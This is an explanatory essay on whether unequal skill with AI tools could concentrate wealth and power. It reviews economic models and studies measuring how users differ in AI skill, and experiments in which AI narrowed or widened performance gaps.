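# Unequal skill with AI tools as a driver of power concentration

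## What the claim says and what must be true for it to hold

AI skill is the ability to get an AI system to do what one wants. It includes setting goals, dividing the work, supplying context, and checking and correcting the output. People differ in this skill, so two people who pay the same price for the same model can get very different results. Suppose both want an analysis of a company's accounts. One types a single request, accepts the answer and passes on a figure the model got wrong. The other uploads the accounts, asks for the analysis in stages, notices the wrong figure and has a corrected version within the hour.

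The difference matters to those two people. A larger claim is that people who are unusually good at directing AI could outperform others by so much that they gain a growing share of wealth and power, even if everyone can buy the same models. Most debate about AI and inequality concerns who owns the technology or who can afford the best version of it. The claim about skill is separate and needs its own evidence.

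Customers on the same plan already use AI very differently. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, by counting the tokens (small units of text) that the model produces while it reasons towards an answer. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many of these tokens as the median user. The count reflects how much hard work people give the model, but someone who runs a badly framed task ten times also scores high, so the sevenfold gap does not measure a difference in skill.

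### Skill, expertise, access and ownership

Other advantages are easy to mistake for AI skill. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of the work, such as law or accounting. An experienced accountant may spot the bad figure while knowing nothing about AI. Access means which models a person can use and how much they can afford to run them. Ownership means holding the assets that earn income from AI: shares, computing hardware, models, data, or firms that use AI. A shareholder in an AI company can grow rich without using AI.

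Interpreting much of the evidence requires separating AI skill from domain expertise. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, cites experiments in which AI helped weaker performers most. In one, nearly 1,200 adults worked on a business problem, and AI removed about three-quarters of the gap between the more and the less educated. This experiment compared people by education rather than AI skill, so its result doesn't directly contradict the claim. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, similarly point out that earlier workplace studies compared people by experience in their field and did not measure how well they used AI.

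Power concentration means that fewer people hold a growing share of wealth or of control over collective decisions. It concerns the balance of power among humans, unlike gradual disempowerment, the argument that humans in general could slowly lose influence as AI replaces their participation. Skilled users can gain wealth by creating new value, for example by building software that no customer could have afforded before. They can also gain it through transfers, in which one person's gain is another's loss. If a well-instructed bargaining agent gets a buyer $500 off a used car, the seller is $500 poorer. Transfers need separate attention because they can make a few people richer without making anyone else better off.

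Public accounts of the divide tend to mix these things. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, from July 2026, describes a class divide between power users, who build software and start companies with AI, and the average American, who uses it as a smarter search bar. Nearly half of US adults used chatbots, mostly to look up information. More than 50 million of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users paid for it, and far fewer wrote code with AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

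The Axios article's discussion of "know-nots" concerns skill. Advanced AI is scarce and expensive, Axios wrote, but "even where it's free, most people don't know what to do with it." Much of the rest is about access. Anthropic's model Fable went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June under US export controls, and only a few trusted organisations could use its more powerful model, Mythos. The article also touches on ownership, since it lists investors and technology giants alongside power users among those with the clearest gains. Its historical parallel, rural electrification, fits access better than skill too. In 1930 nearly 90% of American urban homes had electricity, compared with roughly 10% of farms. Years of federal loans for power lines bridged that gap, and people didn't need hundreds of hours of practice to benefit from electric light.

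The newsletter writer swyx makes a version of this claim about programmers in *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent*. He expects coders who make full use of agents to far outproduce those who stay sceptical or have "skill issues". But swyx considers this divide smaller than those created by soaring company valuations and by pay at the leading laboratories, and says it need not last, because AI also makes it faster to learn to code.

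### Five conditions

Unequal skill concentrates power only if five conditions all hold. Any of them could fail, and we can say in advance what failure would look like.

| Condition | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Users differ in AI skill | People with the same model, budget and domain expertise get much the same out of it, or the best user on one task is no better than average on the next |
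| The difference changes results | Skilled users work in a different way, but their finished work is no better |
| The difference persists as models improve | Each new model serves careless users almost as well as careful ones, or novices catch up after a few weeks of practice |
| The skilled keep the gains | Their income barely moves while employers' profits rise, customers pay less, or AI companies charge more |
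| The gains turn into lasting wealth or influence | Different people come out on top every year, or the money buys no say over collective decisions |

Even a large gap in skill can produce only a small gap in wealth, depending on the later conditions. In an invented example, a worker's skill with AI makes their work worth $100,000 a year more than that of a colleague with the same tools. If the worker keeps 20% of that extra value as income (a pass-through of 20%), saves half of that income, and stays ahead for three years, they end up with $30,000 more wealth, before interest and tax. If they keep all of the extra value, still save half, and stay ahead for twenty years, they end up with $1 million more.

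Pass-through may not be high. Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, mainly advises workers to learn to apply AI to real problems, because people who direct AI systems become more powerful as the systems improve. But Todd also writes that wages for a skill rise less when many others can learn it, and that anyone can learn this one by using the latest tools at work. A very useful skill can still fetch a modest price, as literacy does where nearly everyone can read. Leigh adds that automation shifts part of production from workers to capital, so the owners of capital also compete for the gains, and total income inequality could grow even while wage gaps narrow.

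Some people can gain power through skill with AI tools even when one of these conditions holds only weakly. A fraudster has no employer to share the proceeds with. A founder who is ahead of everyone else for only two years may use that time to build a company, then hold its shares for life, even after the advantage in skill is gone.

### How small differences in skill could produce large differences in income

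The older economic account of technology and inequality is skill-biased technical change, in which technology raises demand for skilled workers and so raises their pay relative to other people's. Computers are the standard example. A firm that installs them wants more employees who can operate them and has less use for some who cannot. Leigh calls it a fairly solid rule of thumb that past technologies favoured people with more education or expertise, and thinks generative AI may break it. The rule could also survive with AI skill in place of education. Even so, skill-biased change usually produces a pay premium for a large group, such as university graduates, which widens inequality but does not by itself give a few people a large share of wealth.

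The superstar effect, which the economist Sherwin Rosen described in 1981, could turn small differences in skill with AI tools into large differences in income. It occurs when one person can serve a whole market. Suppose two tutors face 1,000 pupils, and every pupil would pay $100 for lessons with the better tutor or $95 for lessons with the other. If each tutor has time for only ten pupils, both fill their timetables, and they earn $1,000 and $950. Now suppose each can teach all 1,000 at no extra cost, while their teaching ability stays the same. The weaker tutor can cut the price almost to zero, but the better one can still charge nearly $5 and win every pupil. The better tutor then earns close to $5,000 and the other earns nothing.

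In this example the pupils also get lessons worth $100 for about $5, so they keep most of the value even though one seller takes all the income in the market. The superstar effect therefore makes sellers' incomes very unequal, but it doesn't guarantee the winner a large fortune. The size of the fortune depends on how far ahead of the next-best seller the winner is and how big the market is.

Limited working hours have long kept the effect out of most professions. Recordings let a singer reach millions of listeners, but a slightly better lawyer can still take only so many cases. AI agents could loosen that limit. A person who directs many of them at once can take on work that used to need a whole firm, and a slight edge in choosing goals or catching errors then applies to everything the agents produce. Employers may strengthen the effect if they give the largest computing budgets to whoever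 uses them best.

How far one person can stretch depends on attention. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, modelled this for managers. Each worker on a team takes up a fraction *c* of the manager's time, so the manager can supervise at most 1/*c* workers. AI lowers that fraction:

*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) / (1 + *γK*)

Here *c*₀ is the fraction without AI, *K* is the amount of AI the firm has, and *γ* is how effectively the AI cuts routine supervision. The floor, *f*, is the attention that consequential decisions still require from a person. If *c*₀ is 0.2, a manager without AI can supervise five workers. More AI raises that number without limit if the floor is zero, but a floor of 0.02 caps it at 50.

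Farach's model also lets more skilled managers get more out of the same AI. If all managers have the same floor above zero, a pay gap opens as AI spreads and closes again as everyone approaches the same maximum. The gap lasts only if managers have different floors. For example, a manager with a floor of 0.01 could eventually supervise 100 workers, while a colleague with a floor of 0.02 could supervise at most 50.

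These results rest on simplifying assumptions about how firms form teams and divide pay, and Farach assumed the floors rather than measuring them. The model covers human managers with human workers, so applying it to a person who supervises AI agents is an analogy that needs its own test. If the analogy holds, skilled users who are only faster at routine supervision may lose their advantage as the tools improve and others catch up. The advantage could last if skilled users also need less attention for each important decision, because their judgement is quicker or they know which decisions to look at.

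### Availability, quality and quantity of agents

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026, revised August 2026) offers a framework for the differences that agents could create. It defines agentic inequality as the gaps in power and outcomes that could arise because some people have no agents, or have worse or fewer ones than others.

Availability, the minimum condition, is whether a person can use even one agent. Agents may be illegal or not sold where the person lives. Where an agent is sold, it may still be too expensive, not work in the person's language, or require digital literacy they lack. Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, use of tools and behavioural tendencies. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, since an agent without tools can advise but cannot act. Quantity is the number of agents a person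 can run. Many agents can try several approaches to a problem in parallel, but the benefit of adding more may fall sharply if the agents are so similar that their work overlaps.

Sharp and colleagues treat user skill as a complementary factor rather than one of the three dimensions, alongside domain knowledge, oversight and the way an organisation fits agents into its work. People with equal formal access can therefore still benefit unequally. The three dimensions mostly describe access in the sense defined above, and money can buy much of it. If skill mainly turns access into results, it is worth most to people who already have plenty of access. For example, skill at coordinating agents is of little use to someone who can afford to run only one. Skill and money would then reinforce each other, and it would be hard to tell which had made a person rich.

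Sharp and colleagues think two features separate agents from earlier technologies that some people had and others lacked. The first is scalable delegation, which they liken to directing a distributed workforce and which could bring the superstar effect into ordinary office work. The second is direct competition, in which agents negotiate and bid against each other for their users, so a better agent can gain value for its user at the other side's expense. Sharp and colleagues are less sure that skill will keep mattering. Complex delegation may demand high digital literacy in the short run, but they think specialised technical skill may matter less as people come to delegate in ordinary language.

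*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that the worse-equipped agent predictably loses in negotiations, but leaves open whether this is more troubling than existing kinds of inequality. Agents could also take power away from those who have it now. For example, agents that work for the users of online platforms could reduce the great power those platforms have over them.

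In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. They found that who wrote the instructions often mattered more to the outcome than the information or code the agents shared. They call the underlying ability "machine fluency", meaning the ability to instruct an agent so that it serves one's own objective. Machine fluency is narrower than AI skill, because a person can write excellent instructions and still miss a wrong figure in the agent's output.

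## Measuring how much users differ in AI skill

Researchers have looked for differences in AI skill by asking people to rate themselves, comparing new users with long-time users, rating transcripts of people working with AI, and testing people both alone and with AI. These methods are listed roughly from least to most rigorous. An ideal test would hold the model, the task and the user's domain expertise fixed, so that only the way people direct the AI could explain a difference in results. Existing studies hold only some of these fixed, so the gaps they report may have little to do with skill.

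### Self-reports

Most measures of AI skill are questionnaires in which people judge their own ability. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, counts thirteen such scales and three that score performance. Newer performance tests include GLAT, which has 20 items on generative AI. But answering questions about AI is quite different from directing it. One of the review's research questions is which skills for supervising AI agents lack a validated test.

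Self-ratings are easy to collect but a poor guide to what people can do. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students rated their own skill with generative AI and used a language model in a science task. Their ratings predicted neither how they managed their use of the model nor how well they did. A workshop improved how students managed the model but barely changed their self-ratings, so researchers using only a questionnaire would have missed the improvement. In *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also report a mismatch between self-reported and objective measures.

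One likely reason is that people need some skill to notice their own mistakes. Someone who never checks a model's figures will rarely find a wrong one, and so has little reason to doubt their ability. Surveys of working adults have the same weakness. In 2026, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 users of its AI model Claude, and 57% felt that AI had made their skills more valuable. Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments, and that skills can erode even while people report learning more.

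### Time on the platform

A company that runs an AI service can use the time since a customer signed up as a rough measure of practice. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, using conversations from one week in February 2026. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The longer-standing users succeeded more often, and Anthropic ran three regressions to test whether other differences between the groups explained this.

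The simplest regression has a single predictor, which equals 1 for a user of six months or more and 0 for anyone else:

*success* = *a* + *b* × *long tenure* + *error*

Here *a* is the success rate of newer users, and *b* is the simple difference between the two groups' averages, about 5 percentage points.

A difference like this can arise even if both groups are equally skilled. Suppose that Claude succeeds at 80% of translations and 50% of financial models, whoever is asking. If translations make up 60% of the long-standing users' requests and 40% of the newer users' requests, with financial models making up the rest, the two groups succeed 68% and 62% of the time. The second regression accounts for this by adding fixed effects for tasks, which give each type of task its own baseline success rate. Long-standing users who want corporate valuations, for example, are compared only with newer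 users who want them too. This would eliminate the gap in the invented example, but in Anthropic's data the gap shrank to about 3 percentage points.

The third regression added separate baselines for the Claude model in use, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country. The gap rose by one point, to about 4 points. This suggests that these differences had made long-standing users' advantage look slightly smaller than it was, though the change is small.

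Which of these figures best reflects skill depends on whether skill includes choosing the task. AI skill includes setting goals, and users who learn which jobs Claude does well, and stop giving it the others, have learned something useful. Holding the task fixed also removes that part of their advantage.

None of the regressions shows that practice made anyone better. Early adopters may be more technical people who would have done well on their first day. In its later survey work, Anthropic used time since sign-up as a proxy for enthusiasm. Dissatisfied users also leave, and the data contain nobody who signed up a year ago and then gave up. Suppose 100 people join, half of whom succeed 70% of the time and half 50%, and nobody improves. If half of the weaker group leaves within six months, the 75 who remain succeed about 63% of the time. New users with the original mix succeed 60% of the time,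 so those who stayed appear to have gained about 3 points from experience.

In that example, the stronger users are 20 points ahead of the weaker ones, but the gap between old and new accounts is only 3 points. Comparing users by time on the platform can therefore overstate how much people learn and understate how much they differ in skill.

The success measure could also make careless users look better than they are. Anthropic (2026), in *Economic primitives*, explains that it produces such measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. A model that made a mistake may miss it again when grading the conversation, especially if the user accepted the answer and left. A careful user who objects to the same mistake leaves evidence of it in the transcript.

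Success rates on a platform also depend on which tasks people choose to attempt. The evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. In conversations on Claude's own site, Anthropic estimated that the same success rate held for tasks of about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests this is partly because users break complex work into smaller steps and let Claude correct its course, which is a form of AI skill. But users can also avoid tasks they expect to fail, whereas METR's set of tasks is fixed.

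### Rated transcripts

Transcripts are a better measure of skill than account age because they show what a person asked for, what they checked and whether they caught an error. The largest transcript study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. All the sessions used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

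Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each of these sessions and attribute them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Unequal skill could therefore still affect the outcome, mainly through users' planning decisions.

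Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precise the user's directions were, what the user asked it to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. Ratings are specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert by specifying exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and then catching the case it gets wrong.

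Anthropic used a loose and a strict measure of success. The loose one counts sessions in which the grading model rated the user's goal as at least partly achieved. The strict one, verified success, requires a rating of full success and at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. The estimates compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separate software professionals from everyone else.

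| Outcome | Novice | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% from intermediate to expert |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% from intermediate to expert |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% from intermediate to expert |
| Abandoned with no code written after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% for everyone above novice |

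Most of the difference is between novices and intermediate users. Verified success is at most 5 points higher for experts than for intermediate users. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of the subject brings most of the benefit and that deep mastery adds only a little more.

Anthropic's rating of domain expertise also reflects AI skill. Framing a request precisely, deciding what to verify and correcting the output are part of directing an AI system. An accountant who knew the reconciliation rules but didn't think to state them would get a low rating, despite knowing as much accounting as one who stated them. The gap between 15% and 33% therefore combines the effects of knowing the subject and knowing how to use the agent, and we can't tell from it how much either would matter alone.

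The ratings of expertise and success also come from the same transcript, so the method may create part of the gap. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests also count as hard evidence of success. When a session goes badly, Claude may correct the user more often, which makes the user look less expert. The loose measure, which needs no hard evidence, still shows a gap of 14 to 15 points, so the extra evidence in experts' sessions is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But how the session went could still bias the expertise rating.

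Differences in how much work people get from Claude shrink sharply after adjustment for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Before adjustment, an expert's prompt set off 12 actions and about 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice's. That is more than twice as many actions and more than five times as much output. After adjustment, each step up the scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions and 1.6 times as much output, though more output is not necessarily better.

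Occupation makes less difference than the expertise rating. Anthropic could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions, and told its classifier not to treat coding as a sign that someone codes for a living. People in software occupations reached verified success in 30% of their sessions and everyone else in 26%. In sessions that produced code, the figures were 34% and 29%, and on the loose measure they were 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software professionals on verified success. Their experience delegating to people may help them delegate to agents, but they may also be more likely to say when they have got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

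Other attempts to find skill in transcripts have given inconsistent results. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) tested whether behavioural traits rated from people's conversations with AI helped explain their outcomes. In one set of student conversations from autumn 2024, ten traits explained 13.6% of the variation in outcomes, on top of the 34.2% explained by other information. In the following semester they added only 5.5%, which could have been chance. In coding sessions they added about 1% to 3%. A pattern that separates strong from weak users in one group may therefore not do so in another.

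Few studies measure domain knowledge and AI skill separately, though doing so would help. One exception is *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026), which compared users by both. Of 20 measures of how people worked with the model and what they got out of it, only the rate at which they identified appliances differed significantly between groups, and AI literacy drove that difference. The researchers suggest that AI literacy helps people judge what to do with an answer more than it helps them obtain one. But with 20 measures and the usual 5% threshold for significance, one significant result would be expected by chance alone.

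### Performance alone and with AI

A person who answers a hard question correctly with AI might have answered it correctly without it. Researchers can separate these cases by testing the same people both ways. *ChatBench*, a dataset for this purpose, has 144,000 answers and 7,336 conversations. It covers 396 questions and includes answers that users gave alone, that two AI models gave alone, and that users gave while working with the models. A model's accuracy on its own did not predict how accurate people were when they used it.

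A large improvement with AI doesn't prove that the user is skilled. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI is better at a task than the user, the user can improve a lot just by copying its answers. Skill shows when some people improve more than others who use the same model on equally hard questions.

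Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, built a statistical model to estimate this. They adapted item response theory, which examiners use to work out people's ability and the difficulty of questions from a table of right and wrong answers. In simplified form, their approach gives each person two abilities:

Alone: log-odds of a correct answer = *θ* − *d*

With AI: log-odds of a correct answer = *κ* + *m* − *d*

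Here *θ* is a person's ability when working alone, *κ* is their ability when working with AI, *d* is the difficulty of the question, and *m* is what the AI model contributes. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of a correct answer, 1 means 73%, and 2 means 88%. Suppose two people with a *θ* of 0 face a question of difficulty 0. Alone, each has a 50% chance. With a model that contributes 1, the person whose *κ* is 0 has a 73% chance and the person whose *κ* is 1 has an 88% chance, a difference that their solo results would not have predicted.

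If the model did not estimate everything together, a person who happened to get easy questions in the AI round would look skilled. The model is also Bayesian, so it starts from a plausible range of abilities and narrows that range for each person as answers come in. The estimate for someone with few answers stays close to the average, so a short lucky streak does not count as exceptional skill.

The results of applying the model to 667 people solving reasoning problems indicate that working alone and working with AI draw on separate abilities. A later paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), reports that treating these abilities as distinct improved a standard score of predictive accuracy by 50.9, about five times the standard error of 10.2.

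Riedl and Rosas also rule out copying the AI's answers as the full explanation, because people improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Those who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on the questions the AI could solve, with a correlation of 0.80. A person's results on questions of a particular difficulty did not improve the model's predictions once it accounted for their general ability with AI. This is some evidence that AI skill carries over from one question to another, at least within a single kind of test.

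The people who did best with AI were better at inferring what others know and think, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. This ability did not predict how well people did alone. Riedl and Weidmann take this to mean that skill with AI depends less on technical tricks than on working out what information the model has and lacks, and explaining accordingly. This skill resembles the machine fluency that Imas, Lee and Misra found in people who instruct bargaining agents. Riedl and Rosas estimate that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero got no benefit from AI, but the estimate is very imprecise and is compatible with a sizeable gain or a sizeable loss.

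These results show that the skill exists more firmly than they show how much people differ in it. Access to GPT-4o raised performance by an average of 29 percentage points, and access to Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, raised it by 23, but neither figure measures the gap between skilled and unskilled users. Two abilities can be distinct even if people differ only a little in one of them. The participants also used models far weaker than today's, and they chatted about questions with known answers rather than directing agents through days of work.

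### Who gains from access to AI

If skill matters, giving everyone the same AI should help skilled users more. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use textbooks, videos, articles or other people, but no language model.

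Everyone took a 15-question test beforehand and a 28-question exam afterwards. On the exam, students with ChatGPT averaged 56% and the others 48%. However, the analysis covers only students who finished, and 20 dropped out of the comparison group before the exam, compared with 9 from the ChatGPT group. The true benefit of ChatGPT was larger than 8 points if the weakest students left the comparison group, and smaller if stronger but busier students did.

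Anand and Idan then looked at who benefited. They define AI Interaction Competence, or AIC, as the ability to write precise prompts, filter and verify the output, and refine it through further exchanges. Their regression can be written in simplified form as:

*score* = *a* + *b*₁ × *ChatGPT* + *b*₂ × *AIC* + *b*₃ × (*ChatGPT* × *AIC*) + *controls*

The coefficient *b*₃, which measures how much the benefit of ChatGPT grows as AIC rises, was positive and statistically significant. When Anand and Idan replaced AIC with grades or prior knowledge, they found no significant effect. Students who knew little about the subject gained more from ChatGPT than others did, but only if their AIC was high.

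Anand and Idan's explanation is that ChatGPT gives students no fixed path through the material. Students have to decide what to ask, notice when an explanation is incomplete and turn a series of answers into understanding. Good grades in ordinary courses, where a lecturer chooses the order of topics, may not reflect that ability. Students with low AIC gained little, and Anand and Idan write that some had negative returns, meaning they did worse with ChatGPT than comparable students did without it. They don't give figures for how large the loss was or how many students it affected.

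The main weakness is the AIC score. In their description of the survey, Anand and Idan list AIC among the things students assessed in themselves, but in the results they write that they inferred it from students' behaviour and didn't ask students to assess it. They don't describe the behaviour or how they scored it. If AIC was a self-rating, it has the problems of other self-ratings. The paper's figures also show that enthusiasm is a weak sign of competence, since preferring to study with language models had a correlation of only 0.26 with AIC.

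AI skill is harder to separate from domain expertise here than it would be in law or chemistry, because the students were using a language model to learn about language models. Someone who understood why these models make things up would be better at checking ChatGPT's answers and would also already know some of the exam material. The lack of a significant effect for prior knowledge is only weak evidence that it didn't matter, since an experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

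A roadmap listing the main topics and the order in which to study them reduced the spread of results among novices with ChatGPT. Novices given the roadmap averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 14 points, compared with 38% and 22 points for those who had ChatGPT alone. The roadmap seemed to help students with low AIC most. Neither the higher average nor this larger benefit reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the groups were small. Another group of novices studied for an extra hour each day and did no better, averaging 37%.

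The roadmap contained knowledge about the subject and no advice on prompting. If it really made up for low AIC, part of what separated skilled from unskilled users was knowing what to ask about next. A teacher or employer can supply that on a sheet of paper, so this part of the advantage is easy to copy and a poor basis for lasting wealth.

### How large the gap is

The best available figures support a modest average gap, mostly between novices and everyone else. Long-standing Claude users succeed 3 to 5 percentage points more often than newer ones. In Claude Code, users rated intermediate or higher reach verified success about twice as often as novices, but that ratio also reflects domain expertise and any bias in the ratings, so the effect of AI skill alone is probably smaller. A few people could pull far ahead of everyone else only if there were a large gap at the top, and the difference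 between intermediate and expert users is small.

These measures could still miss exceptional users. A session counts as a success whether it fixes a typing error or produces a program that a thousand firms will buy. Errors in rating people also shrink the measured gap, because some experts are counted as novices and vice versa. None of these studies compares the best 1% of users with the median user while holding the model, budget, task and domain expertise fixed.

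A small gap per task can also grow over a long project. Suppose one user succeeds at 90% of steps and another at 85%, and a project has ten steps that must all go right. If neither notices failures, the first user completes 35% of such projects and the second 20%. If both notice every failure and keep retrying, both finish every project, and the second needs only about 6% more attempts. The ability to catch and repair failures may therefore matter more than the success rate on a single task. Anthropic found the largest relative difference in verified success among sessions that had hit trouble, which experts were nearly four times as likely as novices to rescue.

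## When AI narrows performance gaps and when it widens them

Unequal AI skill can affect income only if it changes people's finished work. Experiments that give AI to only some participants and compare the results have found both a levelling effect, where AI helps weaker performers more and the gap shrinks, and a widening effect, where it helps stronger performers more and the gap grows. Almost all of these experiments group people by education or earlier performance rather than by AI skill.

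### Where weaker performers gained most

Some of the largest studies come from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software, 1,636 of whom received an AI assistant during the study. The assistant used GPT-3, a model many generations behind today's. It read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents got access at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare each agent's change in output with that of colleagues who didn't yet have the assistant.

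Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 0.5 more per hour, a gain of 36%. The most skilled fifth resolved about as many per hour as before, but the share of problems they resolved and their customer satisfaction fell slightly. New agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 resolutions per hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

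The assistant's developer had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of the best agents. The assistant therefore gave weaker agents phrases and diagnostic questions that their best colleagues already knew. The weaker agents retained some of this. During outages, agents who had used the assistant for several months still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, though outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

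For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba ran a randomised test of a similar tool on its shopping platform Taobao. Of 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job, 2,895 received an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided the agents into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. On a five-point scale, access to the assistant raised the ratings of the weakest fifth by 0.81 points and lowered those of the strongest fifth by 0.28. When the strongest agents had access, their customers also came back slightly more often with the same problem.

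The weakest agents used the assistant most, in 39% of their chats compared with 18% for the strongest. Ni and colleagues estimate that going from never using it to always using it would raise a weak agent's rating by about 2.1 points. At that rate, if weak agents had used it only as often as the strongest did, they would have gained about 0.4 points, half their actual gain. Much of the levelling therefore came from weak agents choosing to use the tool more often. The strongest agents' loss may have occurred because the assistant disrupted their routines. These agents handle several chats at once, and using the assistant seems to have made them spend longer on other chats before returning to a waiting customer.

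The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. If all the fifths counted equally and the fourth, which showed no significant change, gained nothing, the average gain would be about 0.16 points, but the measured average was 0.04. The fifths may have counted unequally, or the estimates may partly reflect regression to the mean, in which people improve after an unusually bad month whatever happens. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found that the strongest agents' output also rose once they had the assistant, whereas regression to the mean would have lowered it.

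Both studies compare people whom a firm had already hired for the same job, so they leave out much of the variation in the wider population. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment on education that Leigh cites. The researchers recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025 and divided them by whether they had completed more than half of a degree or similar course after secondary school. Participants had to read several documents, then answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

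The assistant raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.83, shrinking the gap between them from 0.55 to 0.14. Everyone then answered questions about the task without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who hadn't, but they were still 0.20 standard deviations behind more educated people who had also used it. In the chat logs, more educated people used the assistant somewhat more effectively, for example by writing more detailed prompts, which may be one reason it didn't close the gap completely.

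### Where stronger performers gained most

People who run a business have much more to decide than people who answer support chats. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen half could use WhatsApp to message a GPT-4-based adviser that answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other owners received a standard business guide.

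The average effect on revenue and profit was close to zero, but owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those above the median did about 15% better. The loss is better established than the gain, since the 95% confidence interval for the stronger businesses runs from just below zero to 0.38 standard deviations. The effects on the two groups differed by 0.27 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.48.

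Otis and colleagues changed their explanation as they continued the analysis. In 2024, they thought that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, attributes the result to which advice owners followed rather than to differences in their questions or the adviser's answers.

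The average business owner had nearly two dozen AI suggestions to choose from, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* reports that weaker owners tended to follow generic advice to cut prices and advertise more, which often reduced their margins without bringing in enough new customers, while stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. For example, the owner of a cybercafe started renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

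Part of what looks like better judgement could be the advantage of having cash, because the experiment randomised access to the adviser but not the owners' wealth. An owner with healthy profits can afford new stock or a backup power supply, while a struggling owner may find a price cut easier because it needs no money up front.

Roldán-Monés (2026), in *When GenAI Increases Inequality*, studied a spring 2023 debating competition with 142 students from two universities in Spain. After a first round without AI, a random half received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it to prepare for later rounds. Expert judges unaware of the experiment scored recordings of the debates.

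In a 2024 working paper, Roldán-Monés reports that ChatGPT raised the debate scores of students with merit scholarships by 11.8%. Other students' scores rose by 1.5%, which could have been due to chance. With ChatGPT, scholarship holders used more credible evidence and refuted their opponents better, while the other students mainly became clearer. Roldán-Monés argues that debaters can't paste an answer into a live exchange, so they have to recognise good material and adapt it to what their opponent says.

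This result depends on only about 21 scholarship holders, who made up 13% of the students with ChatGPT and 17% of those without it. Dividing students by their first-round scores gives the same pattern, with gains only in the top half, but the working paper reports those gains as 5.2% in one place and as 2.36 points, or about 8%, in another. Students with ChatGPT seemed to win more often against opponents without it but not against opponents who had it too, although these differences were also not statistically significant.

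### The same tool on different tasks

AI can narrow or widen performance gaps within the same occupation. Cruces and colleagues cite three company experiments with 4,867 software developers, in which an AI coding assistant helped less experienced developers more. They also cite a study of more than 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. The age of the model doesn't explain the difference, since the oldest assistant, based on GPT-3, strongly narrowed performance gaps.

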